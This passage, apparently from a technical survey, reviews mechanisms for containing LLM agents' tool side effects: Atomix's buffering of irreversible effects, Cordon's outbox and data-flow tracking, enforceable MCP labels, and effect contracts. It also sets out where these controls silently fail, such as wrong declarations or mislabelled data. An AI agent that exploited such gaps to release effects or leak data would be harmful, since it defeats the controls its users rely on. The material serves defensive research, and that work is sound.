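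A client can do little to check or enforce a remote tool's declared effect without the provider's help. The method in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) compares copies of a tool to see how it handles data, but a client cannot copy a tool that runs on someone else's computers. For remote tools, the method uses worst-case assumptions about the reply instead, which makes those tools less useful.

*Gecko* (2026) avoids the need for a copy by having a language model generate the tool's reply from the tool's schema and an estimate of the current state. An agent can then try out several plans and discard the bad ones without risk. However, the simulation only predicts side effects. If the model has no information about the company's e-mail rule, it will simulate a tracker that sends no e-mail.

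### Holding effects back and undoing them

Software between the agent and its tools can also delay effects until the whole task has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system in which a developer writes a short adapter for each tool, about 17 lines of code. The adapter names the resources that a call touches and puts its effect in one of three main classes:

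| Class | Example | During the task | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| bufferable | writing a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix discards it |
| reversible | reserving a hotel room | the tool runs at once | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| irreversible | sending an e-mail | Atomix holds the call | Atomix discards it |

For example, suppose an agent reserves a hotel, a rental car and a flight, and then writes a confirmation e-mail. Atomix puts the e-mail in a queue and reports only that it is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other two reservations and never sends the e-mail. Atomix also waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish, and abandons a task if something the agent read has since changed.

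The main test of irreversible effects used 500 valid e-mails and 500 that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed or timed out. Atomix sent all of the valid e-mails and none of the invalid ones. A method that only undid effects afterwards let 400 of the invalid e-mails through. Two other methods also stopped all 500, but one needed about 30 lines of code per tool and the other about 50.

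The results for whole tasks are less clear. On simulated shop tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, the method completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Six other methods did so for at most two tasks, but a seventh, which restores an earlier state and replays the task, did so for 16. With so few tasks, a difference of one doesn't show that either method is better, although the replay method sent 200 of the 500 invalid e-mails.

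All this depends on three assumptions: every call with an effect goes through an adapter, the adapters describe the tools correctly, and the software running the agents reports correctly when earlier work has finished. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the second assumption by putting errors into the adapters, with 200 trials for each:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| too many resources listed | no harm, but less work in parallel |
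| too few resources listed | 66 violations of the task's rules |
| wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects released by mistake |
| no way to undo the effect | 35 unwanted effects, with an alert |

In the e-mail test, 300 of the 500 invalid messages got through because the declared class was wrong. So Atomix enforces what follows from a declaration but doesn't check whether the declaration is correct. As with STRIPS, leaving something out is worse than listing too much.

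An honest developer could easily choose the wrong class for `close_ticket`. If the tracker lets users reopen tickets, "reversible" seems right. Atomix would then close the ticket immediately, and the mail program would e-mail the customer. If the task later failed, Atomix would reopen the ticket, but the customer would already have the e-mail. The tool belongs in the irreversible class at this company, but a developer would know that only after learning about the e-mail rule.

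Cordon decides on the task as a whole. It keeps local changes in a copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which earlier results each one is based on. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it, and prepares a message for a chat channel. Each step is routine on its own, but the record shows that the message derives from a secret, so Cordon can stop it before it goes out.

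Chen and colleagues tested Cordon and simplified versions of existing defences on 45 workflows that each ended in a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, whereas the simplified defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. The workflows were built around five kinds of risk that become visible only across a whole task, the same kinds Cordon looks for. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how many problems it would catch in ordinary use.

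Cordon also restored files well enough for the agent to continue in all 15 trials with a failed step. The best of three sets of Git commands did so in 12 trials, because Git does not restore all file permissions. On the 45 workflows, tasks took 23% longer on average with Cordon when the user approved everything, including the time spent waiting for approval.

For commands in its sandbox, Cordon can rely on the file changes it observes. For other tools, it needs declared reads, writes and effects, and it either rejects a tool that can't supply them or records a violation. Chen and colleagues don't claim that Cordon can contain effects it cannot observe.

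Neither system can finalize irreversible effects at several services simultaneously. If an agent has to send two messages through different companies and the second fails permanently after the first has gone out, Atomix can only report what happened. Trofimov and Novikov explain that a solution would need the tools' cooperation. Each service would have to confirm that it could complete its part before any of them went ahead.

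### Enforceable labels for MCP tools

Several proposals from 2026 would have a program act on the labels. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing MCP's optional hints with required tags for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output. A policy engine outside the model would check each call against rules that forbid some data flows or sequences of calls, require others, allow some without asking the user, and allow some only if the user confirms.

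Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user enters a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its e-mail to colleagues. If the appointment is tagged "private" and the e-mail tool is tagged "external write", the engine can block the e-mail. Another rule would require the agent to notify every participant after moving a meeting.

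Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a certain length for violations of a rule. Alloy quickly found a leak when there were no policies. After the policies were added, it found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. The policy engine did not exist yet.

Other designs differ in what they label. In *SMCP* (2026), a policy engine compares each call with the tool's capabilities and with information about the session, such as its risk level. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches permissions to the data. If tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the permissions B of the result are:

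B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the set of permissions that the tool can pass on. If an agent summarises a public manual together with a ticket that only staff may see, the summary may go only to staff.

All three designs enforce rules about labels, but none ensures that the labels are accurate. If the tracker's author marks customers' phone numbers as public, the engine will allow their release. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools, but think an open market would need certification or a restriction to trusted vendors.

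Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, state this dependence as a theorem. For each call c, an "effect contract" κ(c) lists at least every effect that the call can have, including effects on third parties. The user's grant C lists the effects that the agent may cause during the task. A program lets a call through only if its whole contract is within the grant, and refuses any call without a contract. If the contracts are true, then:

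Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C

Therefore, no permitted call can have an effect outside the grant. A program can check the second inclusion quickly by comparing two lists. The first inclusion is an assumption about the tool, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it. They write that a wrong contract "breaks soundness silently".

For some resources, a sandbox can enforce the first inclusion. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox for skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents. The sandbox checks every action against the capabilities the skill declared, so the skill cannot use an undeclared file or network address. AgentBound does the same for local MCP servers.

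A sandbox around `close_ticket` cannot do this for the e-mail, because another program sends it. The company has to discover that effect and add it to the contract. Wei and Xiong suggest building contracts from several sources, including code analysis and observed behaviour, and revoking a contract as soon as an effect outside it appears. For the tracker, a trial run in the copy with the mail program would reveal the missing entry before an agent relied on the contract.
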